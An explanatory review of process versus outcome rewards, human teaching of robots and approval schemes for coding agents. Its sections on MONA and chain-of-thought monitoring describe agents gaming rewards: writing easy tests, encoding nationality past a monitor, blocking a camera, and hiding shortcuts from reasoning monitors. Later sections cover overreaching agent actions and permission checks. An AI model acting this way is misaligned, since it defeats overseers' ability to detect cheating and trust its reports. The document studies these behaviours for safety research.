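*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, September 2026) still describes training as relying heavily on outcome rewards, and argues that this makes learning slow on long tasks. If a task has ten parts and a model has a 30% chance of getting each one right, it gets all ten right in about one attempt in 170,000. Until it does, every attempt earns 0, so GRPO gives the model nothing to learn from, as with the robot that always fails. If each part had its own reward, the model would earn each one on about 30% of its first attempts.

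Fu and colleagues reward partial progress by segment, using one reference solution that someone must supply for each task. On extremely hard mathematics problems, outcome rewards did not improve the model, while segment rewards did when it could write at length. They also warn that simple ways of rewarding partial progress often lead a model to a suboptimal strategy, which their method avoids.

The older ways of scoring steps are harder to use with software agents and research assistants. An agent's step may be a web search or a change to a file, and repeating it can give a different result. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls rollout estimates unreliable, and infeasible for long, complex agent tasks. Finishing a 20-step sum 16 times from every step takes 320 short pieces of text. Doing the same for an agent that makes 200 tool calls over several hours would take 3,200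 partial reruns of the job.

The definition of a good step also changes when a model relies on retrieved or recorded evidence. *PRO-Step* (2026) points out that research on step scoring still concentrates on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. A model that looks things up can reason validly from a passage it has misread, so the method scores each step both for its logic and for whether the retrieved text supports it. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) similarly checks an agent's intermediate results. It keeps this score separate from the outcome reward because two attempts with the same final answer can differ in how well the recorded evidence supports them.

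No standard method has emerged. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes one system that estimates how promising each step is and how much progress it makes, and another that grades software agents against a written list of criteria. It also reports that the best reward depends on model size. Smaller models benefit from staged rewards, while larger ones learn faster from simpler but still frequent rewards. Step-level feedback is thus returning where success is too rare to learn from, but it is used more to check work against evidence or a reference than to judge every line of reasoning.

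### Strategies that no single judgement would approve

An agent that trains on results can also learn a bad strategy whose individual steps all look acceptable. Suppose it writes easy tests for a program and then writes code that passes them. Neither step is wrong by itself, but together they produce a program that doesn't work. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps to earn the undeserved reward.

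Rewarding each step does not prevent this if training adds the rewards up. In the experiment at Google DeepMind, a judge scored the agent's tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem, and this score counted for a tenth as much as the score for the code. Suppose the agent's code passes 60% of thorough tests and 100% of easy ones:

| Tests | Score for the tests | Score for the code | Total |
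|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Easy | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the total score, so the agent learns to write easy tests. The step score for the tests doesn't prevent this, because easy and hard tests are both correct.

MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action only on its own reward:

choose the action with the highest r_I + r_A

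The immediate reward is r_I. The approval, r_A, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Like TAMER, MONA ignores later rewards. In the table, both options for writing the tests now give the agent 0.1, so it has no reason to prefer easy tests. It can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests and then a solution for each of many small programming problems. The agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned more reward than the MONA agents but wrote worse programs, as measured by a separate set of good tests.

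In the second, the same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to accept or reject the applicant. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "right" decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. Both agents soon avoided the penalty, but the one with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through its tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote approvingly of a low debt ratio. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it stressed how little money was left over. When the researchers changed the nationality in the applications, this agent's score fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

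In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. The episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. By blocking the camera with one box, the agent could push both in and earn 2 points instead of 1, minus 0.01 for every step. With MONA, the agent pushed in one box. When the researchers let it count rewards further into the future, it eventually learned to block the camera. Inaccurate approval made a fully short-sighted agent less reliable, but over some range of horizons the agent still did the task without blocking the camera.

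### What short-sighted training costs

An agent trained with MONA will not discover a plan that its overseer fails to appreciate, even if the plan is excellent. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players took its 37th move in the second game for a mistake, and only later recognized it as brilliant. A trainer who had graded that move in advance would probably have trained it away. But if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each new state, the agent performs at least as well as the expert, because it always picks the best available action by that measure. Even so, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm and developers could still catch most cheating by monitoring.

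The approval must not depend on what happens after the step. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model finished each case, and its result served as the approval. The agent quickly learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of its summary, and nationality affected the decisions again. This rules out rollouts as a source of approval, although they take the least effort of any way to score steps. MONA requires an overseer to judge whether a step looks like a good idea, which takes more effort.

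It also leaves single steps open to gaming. In the programming experiment, an agent could in a single turn write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. An agent can also gain by making a bad action look promising to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to make each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately.

### Penalizing what a model writes about its reasons

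Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and this text often reveals cheating. A coding agent may write that it will skip the real work and make the tests pass. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper OpenAI published in March 2025, found that a model could read a stronger model's reasoning to catch it cheating, and that this could work far better than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Developers may be tempted to use such a monitor to penalize models during training.

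A penalty on the words changes different behaviour from a penalty on the act. Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds 40% of the time, a shortcut always earns the full reward of 1, and the penalty is 0.8:

| Behaviour | No penalty | Penalty for mentioning a shortcut | Penalty for taking one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

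Under the penalty for mentioning shortcuts, the model does best by taking a shortcut and leaving it out of its reasoning. The values in the last column hold only if a checker catches every shortcut. If it caught only half, a shortcut would be worth 0.6, which is still more than an honest attempt.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google produced this effect by accident. The run applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

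Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail. The run was small and contributed to no production model. The 61% refers to how often words related to cheating appeared. Features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

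OpenAI's researchers found that a light penalty on a model's reasoning can improve its behaviour, but under stronger pressure models learned to hide their intentions, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. Google cites its own accidental training against its models' reasoning as a reason for not penalizing what they write there. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic. It argues that they can make a model look better behaved than it is, and that later models may learn to do the same if developers train them on its reasoning.

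Leaving a model's reasoning out of the reward may not fully protect it from distortion. In the toy experiments of *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalized a model when its final output mentioned that it had cheated in a certain way. These mentions disappeared from its reasoning too, although the reasoning was not penalized. The same model writes both, and what it learns about one can carry over to the other.

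The distinction is hardest to draw in mathematics, where the written steps are both the work and the account of it. Uesato and colleagues caution that these steps need not reflect how a model reached its answer. Correcting Tyrion's second line gives a pupil a better explanation to read, but it doesn't show whether the model multiplied by 2 because there are two days or because word problems with a 2 at the end often need it. The same difficulty arises with agents when a scorer receives the reasoning and the tool call together as one step, as they appear in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*. A developer who wants to keep the reasoning informative would have to score only the search, the file or the submitted solution.

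## How an agent's behaviour draws out detailed correction or high-level guidance

A person who teaches a robot can choose after each attempt whether to correct a detail or give broader guidance, and the robot's behaviour influences that choice. Companies that train language models, by contrast, decide in advance whether to score steps or answers. A robot's owner will probably talk about the cup if the robot knocks one over, but may explain where things belong if it tidies the whole kitchen and puts everything in the wrong cupboards. Researchers have measured how errors, hesitation and signs of progress change people's feedback, mostly with simulated agents or recordings of robots. They have also built agents that learn to take higher-level advice, so that a teacher can begin with single movements and later name a place or a subtask.

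### Six videos of a robot making salad

In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues, 2024), online participants watched six videos, each about 20 seconds long, of a robot arm making a salad. The arm had to pour the right ingredients into a bowl from four cups, each of which could hold an ingredient or dishwasher pods, or be empty. In two videos the arm correctly added lettuce or tomatoes. In the other four it poured dishwasher pods into the salad, poured from an empty cup, failed to grip the tomato cup, or spilled onion outside the bowl.

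After each video, participants saw an on-screen request to help the robot perform better. They marked the start and end of the stretch of video their feedback applied to, and could give up to five pieces of feedback. One group of 32 people chose between verdicts ("good" or "bad") and instructions from a list of seven: four directions of movement, opening or closing the gripper, and "none". Another 30 typed whatever they liked.

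| Effect of errors on | Verdict or instruction | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Stretch of video marked | Narrower | Narrower, but weak evidence |
| Kind of feedback | More instructions, fewer verdicts | Longer comments |
| Time spent teaching | Longer | No significant difference |

Huang and colleagues write that errors drew feedback of "lower granularity", meaning finer feedback on a narrower stretch. In the first group, people marked narrower stretches and spent more time on errors they considered more severe. In the free-text group, severity had no significant effect on either measure.

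Part of the first group's result may come from the options they were given. "Close gripper" applies only when the gripper should close, while "good" can cover a whole video, so anyone who switches from evaluating to instructing is likely to mark a shorter stretch. The free-text group did not choose from set options, and their difference in width was barely significant (p = 0.043). A video with one mistake also has an obvious place to mark, which a faultless video lacks.

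Even when the robot completed its task, some people criticised details of how it did so. In the free-text group, some marked most of a successful video, while others picked out a short piece or a single action. One person thought the robot should have started with the tomatoes, and another wanted it to pour into the exact centre of the bowl.

### When the fault is a missing concept

Participants rated the dishwasher pods as the worst error, at 4.3 on a scale where 5 meant "very poor", but they responded to it with a plain "good" or "bad" more often than to any other error. Severity alone therefore does not explain when people give instructions. One participant said the problem was "not about movements, more like not knowing a concept".

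The arm had moved well, but the list contained only instructions about movement. Some participants used the list anyway and directed the arm to a cup with the right ingredient. A robot could learn from this to avoid the place where the pods stood rather than the pods themselves, and so pour them into the next salad if they were in another cup. Answering "Bad" is safer but vague, since the robot cannot tell whether the fault lay in the cup, the pouring or the timing.

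Someone in the free-text group could write that dishwasher pods "do not belong in this salad". This remark is about a feature, and it applies wherever the pods are. FLEX, the system that edits a robot's list of features, was designed to use this kind of correction. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* argues that words suit this purpose better than demonstrations because features often depend on what things mean.

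Many people used free text to report an error without saying how to fix it, for example that the robot had missed the bowl. A few encouraged the robot after a failure with remarks such as "you'll get it next time". A learner that scored comments by how friendly they sounded would count such remarks as praise for a failed grip.

### Pointing at the next object

Because players of Sophie's Kitchen, the cake-baking game, had used rewards to point the simulated robot towards its next object, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, gave new players a separate signal for this. Thomaz describes how it worked. Before each action, the robot paused for 1.5 seconds. If the player right-clicked on the bowl during the pause, the robot chose at random among the actions that involved the bowl. Otherwise it chose by its own estimates, as before. Players could still reward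 or punish it after the action. Thomaz compared people who had both signals with people who could only reward and punish:

| Average per player | Rewards only | Rewards and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to learn the task | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions needed | 816 | 368 |
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 |

Guidance more than halved the number of actions. Thomaz also trained 20 agents personally on an easier version of the task, rewarding or punishing every action, and guidance cut the number of actions by 39%. Guidance may have helped ordinary players more because the robot learned less from their rewards alone, but the tasks differed in difficulty, so the two figures are hard to compare.

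This guidance is fine-grained because it concerns only the next action. But it is less specific than an instruction, since the player names the object and the robot decides what to do with it.

### Looking, slowing down and showing a graph

A teacher can guide an agent best when the agent does not know what to do and the teacher can see this. In a later version of the game, before each action, the robot turned to look for one second at the object of every action it rated about equally good. It looked around for up to four seconds when it had four such options, but only once when it had one.

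When the robot looked around, 48% of players' guidance came when it had at least three options, compared with 36% when it did not look around. The share that came when it had at most three options fell from 85% to 79%. (Both shares include moments with exactly three options, so they add up to more than 100%.) People gave more of their guidance when the robot needed it. But looking around also made the pause longer when there were more options, so players may have responded to the extra time without understanding the signal. Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) write in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* that the looking made guidance less redundant but did not further improve the robot's learning.

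Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *A Need for Speed*, used time itself as the signal. Their simulated dog carried out commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room" while a person rewarded or punished it. It walked slowly when it was unsure of its next move and quickly when it was confident. The program measures uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is the probability that a given move is the right one, and the sum runs over all the moves. The time per step, in seconds, is then:

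T = 0.5 + 1.5 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(H − 0.5)))

| What the dog believes about its next move | Entropy | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of one move | 0 | 0.51 |
| 90% for one move, 10% for another | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 50% for each of two moves | 0.69 | 1.81 |
| 25% for each of four moves | 1.39 | 2.00 |

Sixty people each trained two virtual dogs in three simulated homes. A dog that changed speed learned in less time than one that always took 2 seconds per step, and in fewer actions than one that always took half a second. People trained all three kinds of dog about equally successfully. When the dog that changed speed slowed down, people responded to a larger share of its steps.

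Here too, people may only have needed more time. One participant felt less stressed when the dog slowed down, because there was time to decide between reward and punishment. Participants who had read that the dog's speed reflected its confidence gave more explicit feedback than those who had not, but their dogs learned no faster. Of the participants who expressed a preference, 73% preferred a dog with a constant speed, which they found easier to predict or control.

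Li and colleagues displayed information about the agent directly, as a bar graph above a game of Tetris. In their experiment, 51 people trained TAMER agents over up to a week. Some saw how uncertain the agent was about each placement, some saw how many lines it had cleared in each game, and some saw no graph.

| Graph | Feedback, compared with no graph | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|
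| None | – | 927 |
| Lines cleared | 1.7 times more | 1,242 |
| Uncertainty | 3.9 times more | 645 |

The uncertainty graph drew by far the most feedback, but the agents trained with it scored lowest. The differences in score are not statistically significant, so the graph may not have harmed learning, but there is no sign that the extra feedback helped.

The way the program calculated uncertainty may explain this. It measured how different the current board was from the most similar boards on which the agent had already received feedback. Any button press therefore lowered the bar, whether the trainer's judgement was right or wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that people worked to shrink the bars and paid less attention to the quality of play. They also found that trainers who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire produced worse agents when they saw the uncertainty graph, but this was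 one of 24 correlations they tested and could easily be chance.

### Playing badly to get attention

An agent can also draw more feedback by performing worse. *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) tested this with TAMER agents that played Tetris. In one group, the agent always made the move for which it predicted the most praise. In a second group, it made worse moves whenever its trainer gave feedback less often. A third group separated the effect of bad play from the effect of its timing. Each agent in that group copied the schedule of bad moves that another trainer's less frequent feedback had produced, so the timing did not depend on its own trainer's feedback.

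Among all the trainers analysed, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. Knox and colleagues then looked only at people whose agents had learned to play reasonably well, reasoning that trainers would not notice a lapse in an agent that always plays badly. In this smaller sample, the agents that reacted to silence received the most feedback, but the difference from the well-behaved agents was only marginally significant, with 10 people in one group and 16 in the other. Peng and colleagues later cited the experiment as showing that deliberate bad moves can encourage feedback, but this result is too weak to support that claim.

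Bad play did harm learning, as the agents that always made their best move learned significantly better than those in either of the other groups. Knox and colleagues suggest that feedback on poor moves teaches an agent to tell bad moves from mediocre ones, when it needs to tell good moves from the best. They also suggest that trainers may have become frustrated and judged less carefully.

### From "turn right" to "go to this point"

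The buttons in these experiments let a teacher give more or less information, but always at the same level. To give higher-level advice, the teacher needs an agent that understands it. *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (2021), by Watkins, Darrell and colleagues, describes a four-step method for building one. The hardest test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. Low-level advice gave the robot a direction at every step, such as "west", and high-level advice gave it a point to reach, such as (3, 4).

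1. The robot learns to follow directions by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward for doing what the advice says. It learns this quickly because following "west" is much easier than solving a maze.

2. The coach uses directions to lead the robot through practice mazes. The program records every state and action, together with the point that the robot was heading for. It then deletes the directions from the record and trains a second policy to produce the same leg movements when it receives only the points. If "east, east, north" brought the robot to (3, 4), those movements become an example of how to obey "go to (3, 4)".

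3. The coach leads the robot through a new maze by naming a few points along the way. The program records this too, deletes the points and trains a third policy that sees only the maze and the goal.

4. The robot solves the maze without advice.

In both steps 2 and 3, a teacher uses advice that the robot already understands to get good behaviour from it, and the robot then learns to produce that behaviour with less advice. Step 2 is necessary because some high-level advice is very hard to learn by trial and error. The four-legged robot hardly improved when it received points from the start.

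At the same stage of training, the robot coached with points solved 77% of small mazes and 56% of medium ones, while the robot coached with directions solved 25% and 4%. Neither method worked in the largest mazes. In a grid world with doors and boxes, subgoals given in words, such as "open the blue door", worked better than action advice on some tasks and worse on others.

Watkins and colleagues also counted how much supervision each method needed. In a simpler maze, where a dot replaced the robot, the best high-level advice needed an eighth as much supervision as demonstrations did, even including the supervision used to teach the agent to understand advice. But they counted every piece of advice, every demonstrated action and every reward as one unit, and a person may need much longer to choose a good point on a map than to press an arrow key. When researchers from the same university coached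 the agents themselves, agents in the grid world did slightly worse on average after 30 minutes of coaching than after 30 minutes of demonstrations, though only three people tried each method.

A teacher who moves to high-level advice must also be able to return to lower-level advice. About half of the grid-world policies that followed high-level advice did poorly on the new tasks, and the researchers had to train them further with lower-level advice. An agent can also learn the wrong meaning for an instruction. If every practice example of "open the door" has a door straight ahead, the agent may react to the door and ignore the words.

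### Corrections in words

*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) places a layer of short phrases between a robot's task and its movements. At each step, a model predicts a phrase, such as "move arm forward", from the camera image and the task. It then predicts the exact movement from the image, the task and the phrase. If the robot has to pick up a can and begins to close its gripper too early, a person can say "move arm forward", and the model determines the speed and exact direction. Once the person stops intervening, the model goes back to predicting its own phrases.

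The program learns from the correction by storing the person's phrase with the image and the task, then retraining the model only on choosing phrases. The robot could already move forward, so it only has to learn that it should do so here. Belkhale and colleagues report that this improved the robot 50% more than a leading method in which people take over by remote control.

Finer phrases, such as "move arm forward slowly", would tell the robot more about the movement than coarser ones, such as "reach the object", but would be harder to predict. Belkhale and colleagues chose a level between the two partly because a program could label it automatically from the robot's own movements. People who had labelled recordings often misjudged the direction of a movement because of the camera angle, or misplaced the moment when one movement ended and the next began. A person who corrects a robot through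 a camera could make the same mistakes.

Yell At Your Robot, a 2024 system by Shi and colleagues, lets a person give higher-level guidance by correcting the robot's choice of the next subtask, while the robot works out the movements. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robot safety, notes that such corrections can keep the robot from failing partway through a task. They also provide new training data that helps it avoid the same failure later.

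In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), the robot's own checks determine when a person gives a correction. The system writes a program for the task, runs it and uses a vision model to check each subgoal. If a subgoal fails, the person watches the failure and offers advice such as "grasp the cup from the top". The system saves this advice in a file of skills and rewrites the program. In the user study, people first teach the robot to stand a cup upright on a table and then a box on a shelf, with and without the saved skills, to measure whether earlier corrections reduce the number of new ones.

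A detailed correction can become a general rule if the robot saves and reuses it. For example, a person might say "Grasp the cup from the top" after one failed grasp, and the robot might then grasp every cup that way. The person may not have intended this, particularly if the first cup had a broken handle.

A second model can also take over the coaching. In *CoachSI* (2026), a vision-language model uses the robot's camera images to repeatedly pick the next instruction from a list of steps for the task. The program keeps the successful attempts, replaces each step's instruction with the whole-task instruction, and trains the robot on these relabelled attempts. This resembles the third step of the maze method. In one example, a robot that had stalled after its first subgoal later finished the whole task in a new scene without a coach. People still have to write the list of steps and provide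 demonstrations, but nobody has to watch every attempt.

### Whether an agent can ask for a higher level

The experiments measured how much feedback people gave, when they gave it and how long a stretch of behaviour they marked. An agent can influence all three to some extent, although the evidence on amount is mixed. The experiments do not show that an agent can choose the level at which people teach it, for example by fumbling to get help with a movement or acting smoothly to get feedback on its goals.

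Most of the experiments could not have detected a change in the level of feedback. People who trained the Tetris agents and the simulated dog had buttons for reward and punishment, and players of Sophie's Kitchen could add only the name of an object, so none of them could tell the agent that it had misunderstood the goal. Huang and colleagues let one group write freely, but they measured the length of each comment and of the stretch of behaviour it applied to, and did not sort the comments by level. A comment's length does not show its level, because a ten-word comment can correct a grip or explain a rule about food.

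The study by Hilpert and colleagues is still the most direct evidence that an agent's behaviour affects the level at which people respond. Its participants watched recordings of a robot and talked about its workings or its goals depending on the kind of fault. The dishwasher pod video also suggests this effect, since a smooth movement with a foolish result led some people to abandon movement instructions. But that was a single video, and it also showed the most severe error, so we can't tell whether people were responding to the severity or to the contrast between movement and result.

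Signals of uncertainty may even lead teachers to give lower-level feedback. Peng and colleagues note that a dog in a long corridor can be certain of its next step without knowing which room to go to, because every possible task requires it to leave the corridor. It therefore walks fast, although this would be a good time to tell it about the goal. It slows down at the junction, where the teacher is most likely to respond to the next turn. A signal would have to show uncertainty about the task itself to invite high-level guidance.

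A proper test would assign agents at random to show different kinds of fault, let every teacher comment on actions, features and goals, and count how often they chose each. The agents would also need to respond to the teaching, unlike the videos in the salad study, which never changed. Huang and colleagues caution that people may teach differently in person, over a longer period, with a robot that adapts to them.

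### The agent that looks competent

If people give detailed correction in response to errors, an agent that seems to make no errors may receive too little of it. Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Chi and Malle in which people instructed agents less often as the agents' inappropriate behaviour became rarer. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues note in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* that people in earlier research with TAMER gave a lot of feedback at first and very little later.

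Much of this decline in feedback is harmless, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections. Knox and colleagues expected teachers to cut their feedback sharply once an agent was doing reasonably well. They compared people who knew they were teaching with people who thought they were only commenting on a recording, and found no difference in how often the two groups gave feedback. Visible progress can even keep people involved, as it did for the Tetris trainers who could see how many lines the agent had cleared, although those trainers had a score that showed how well the agent was really playing.

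The danger is that skilful movement can hide a mistake caused by a missing concept. People in the salad study judged the robot with the dishwasher pods harshly because they could see the pods. If the cups had been opaque, they would have seen a steady arm pour something into a bowl, and many would presumably have pressed "good". A robot usually gets better at moving long before it learns everything about food.

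An experiment with Leonardo, a humanoid robot that learns from spoken instructions, provides some evidence of what happens when a robot doesn't show that it is confused. Thomaz had people teach it the names of three coloured buttons and then ask it to switch them all on. For nine people, the robot followed their pointing with its eyes, nodded, and looked confused when it failed to understand. For another nine, it gave no such signs unless they asked.

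| Average time to teach the names | With signs | Without signs |
|---|---|---|
| At most one error in the session | 41 s | 25 s |
| Two or more errors | 65 s | 250 s |

Teaching without the signs was faster as long as nothing went wrong. When something did go wrong, people often didn't notice until the robot pressed the wrong button, and then they had to work out which earlier step had caused the mistake. The groups were small, but the difference in sessions with several errors was highly significant.

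Signs of uncertainty help only if the agent's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose the simulated dog is 99% confident in a wrong move. It spends about 0.52 seconds on that step under Peng and colleagues' formula. A typical human response takes between 0.54 and 1.09 seconds, according to the study they used to set the dog's speed, so the dog starts its next step before most people can object to the wrong one.

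Its learning algorithm, which interprets silence as Loftin and colleagues proposed, could make this worse. The dog may take the trainer's silence as approval, become more confident and walk just as fast next time. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm cannot properly handle a trainer who changes strategy during training, as people do when they relax because the dog seems to understand. The agent could partly remedy this by pausing for feedback at some randomly chosen steps, however confident it is. Pauses are probably safer than deliberate mistakes, which made the Tetris agents learn worse.

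## Supervising software agents by action, by plan or by result

Many software agents already pause for human input, and their users can choose how often. A coding agent is a language model that can read and change a program's files and run commands. A computer-use agent operates a web browser or other programs by clicking and typing. Either can take dozens of actions on a single request, so the user has to decide whether to approve each action, review a plan beforehand or only check the result.

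### One request and three chances to object

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a Trash to a bookmark manager, so that people can restore deleted bookmarks. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) used this task in an experiment described below. The agent first reads the code and writes a plan to mark deleted bookmarks with a date instead of removing them, hide them from lists and searches, and remove them permanently after 30 days. If the developer accepts the plan, the agent edits the files and runs commands, asking permission as it goes. When it finishes, the developer can read the changed code, run tests, or delete a bookmark and try to restore it.

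| Point of review | What the developer sees | A fault the developer could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Action | A command that empties a database before a test | The command names the real database, not the test copy |
| Plan | "Remove permanently after 30 days" | The developer has promised users 90 days |
| Result | A working Trash | Restored bookmarks have lost their tags |

Each of these faults is hard to see at the other two points. The plan may mention only that the agent will run tests. The 30-day limit is one number among many edits, and someone trying out the finished Trash would have to wait a month to notice it. The lost tags may come from several edits that all look correct.

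Approving an agent's commands one at a time is micro-management. Reviewing its plan is usually high-level steering, but less so when the plan is detailed enough to list every file the agent will change.

### What a refusal changes

If the developer refuses a command, the agent does not run it and usually looks for another way to continue. The refusal stays in the text the model reads during that session, so it can affect later actions. A rule in a settings file can also apply to later sessions, but it controls what the surrounding software allows. Feedback to a software agent changes the model itself only if someone later uses it for training, whereas each button press in TAMER or COACH changes the agent's predictions or policy.

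Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, trained a model this way. Their model asks users questions about a website they want, and a second model writes a specification from the answers. Users could reply that they did not care about a question, and the training penalized the model according to how often they did. With this signal alone, the share of users' requirements met by the specifications rose from 52.7% to 53.6%. It reached 55.9% when the researchers added scores from an evaluator that had access to the requirements. Another language model simulated the users, so the experiment shows that such training is possible but not how well it would work with people.

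### Approving one command after another

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Users rejected only 3% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not show that people were careless.

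To test how carefully people read the requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers take part in a coding study without telling them what behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check, which reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts also show how far the two overlapped:

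| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The check alone would have stopped 89.0% of the dangerous commands, and also requiring a tester's approval would have raised that to only 89.6%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since testers approved most dangerous commands even early on.

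Anthropic was testing its own product, and the results supported a change it wanted to make. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, and they might have read more carefully if their own files had been at risk. The 89% also doesn't measure how often the automated check blocks harmless commands.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But a model graded the harm. Users also were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so the groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

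People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action, and a second left the decisions to an automated review. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

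The group with rules stopped about 40% of the overreaching actions, the group that judged every action stopped about 60%, and the automated review stopped about 54%. The gap between the last two is small enough to be chance. Both figures for human approval are far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's test.

Much of this difference may come from how common the bad actions were. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment deserved a refusal, so anyone who read the requests would soon have become suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Yan's requests also concerned everyday matters such as purchases and messages, which most people can judge more easily than a typed command. This suggests that action-by-action approval works best when requests are few, easy to understand and fairly often bad. A good coding agent makes many requests, most of them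 harmless and many of them hard to understand.

### Rules that postpone the decision

The participants in Yan's experiment who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them while the agent was working. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time people spent setting them. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why people who set rules approved more of the overreaching actions.

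Programmers tend to make the opposite mistake by checking too little. Anthropic reports that about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about such decisions. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People may overestimate how careful they are, and few of Anthropic's testers behaved like careful readers.

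About three-quarters of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and almost two-thirds said they did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly all said they were more willing to let an agent read something than change it. This selective checking is a sensible use of limited attention, but it depends on people noticing that a request is unusual before they click. One interviewee, under pressure to deliver work within three hours, described reading nothing and testing the program afterwards.

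Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approval as evidence of what people want. This matters most if a company uses approvals for training. A model trained on the answers of Anthropic's testers would receive approval for 86% of the dangerous commands.

### Why people reject more plans

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, 13 times the rate for permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more, but plans may just be wrong more often, because the agent writes them while it is still working out what the user wants. A plan also contains many choices, and one bad choice is enough for a rejection.

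The effect of bundling choices can be large. Suppose a plan contains 16 separate choices, and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each one, independently of the others. The chance of at least one objection is:

1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 0.39

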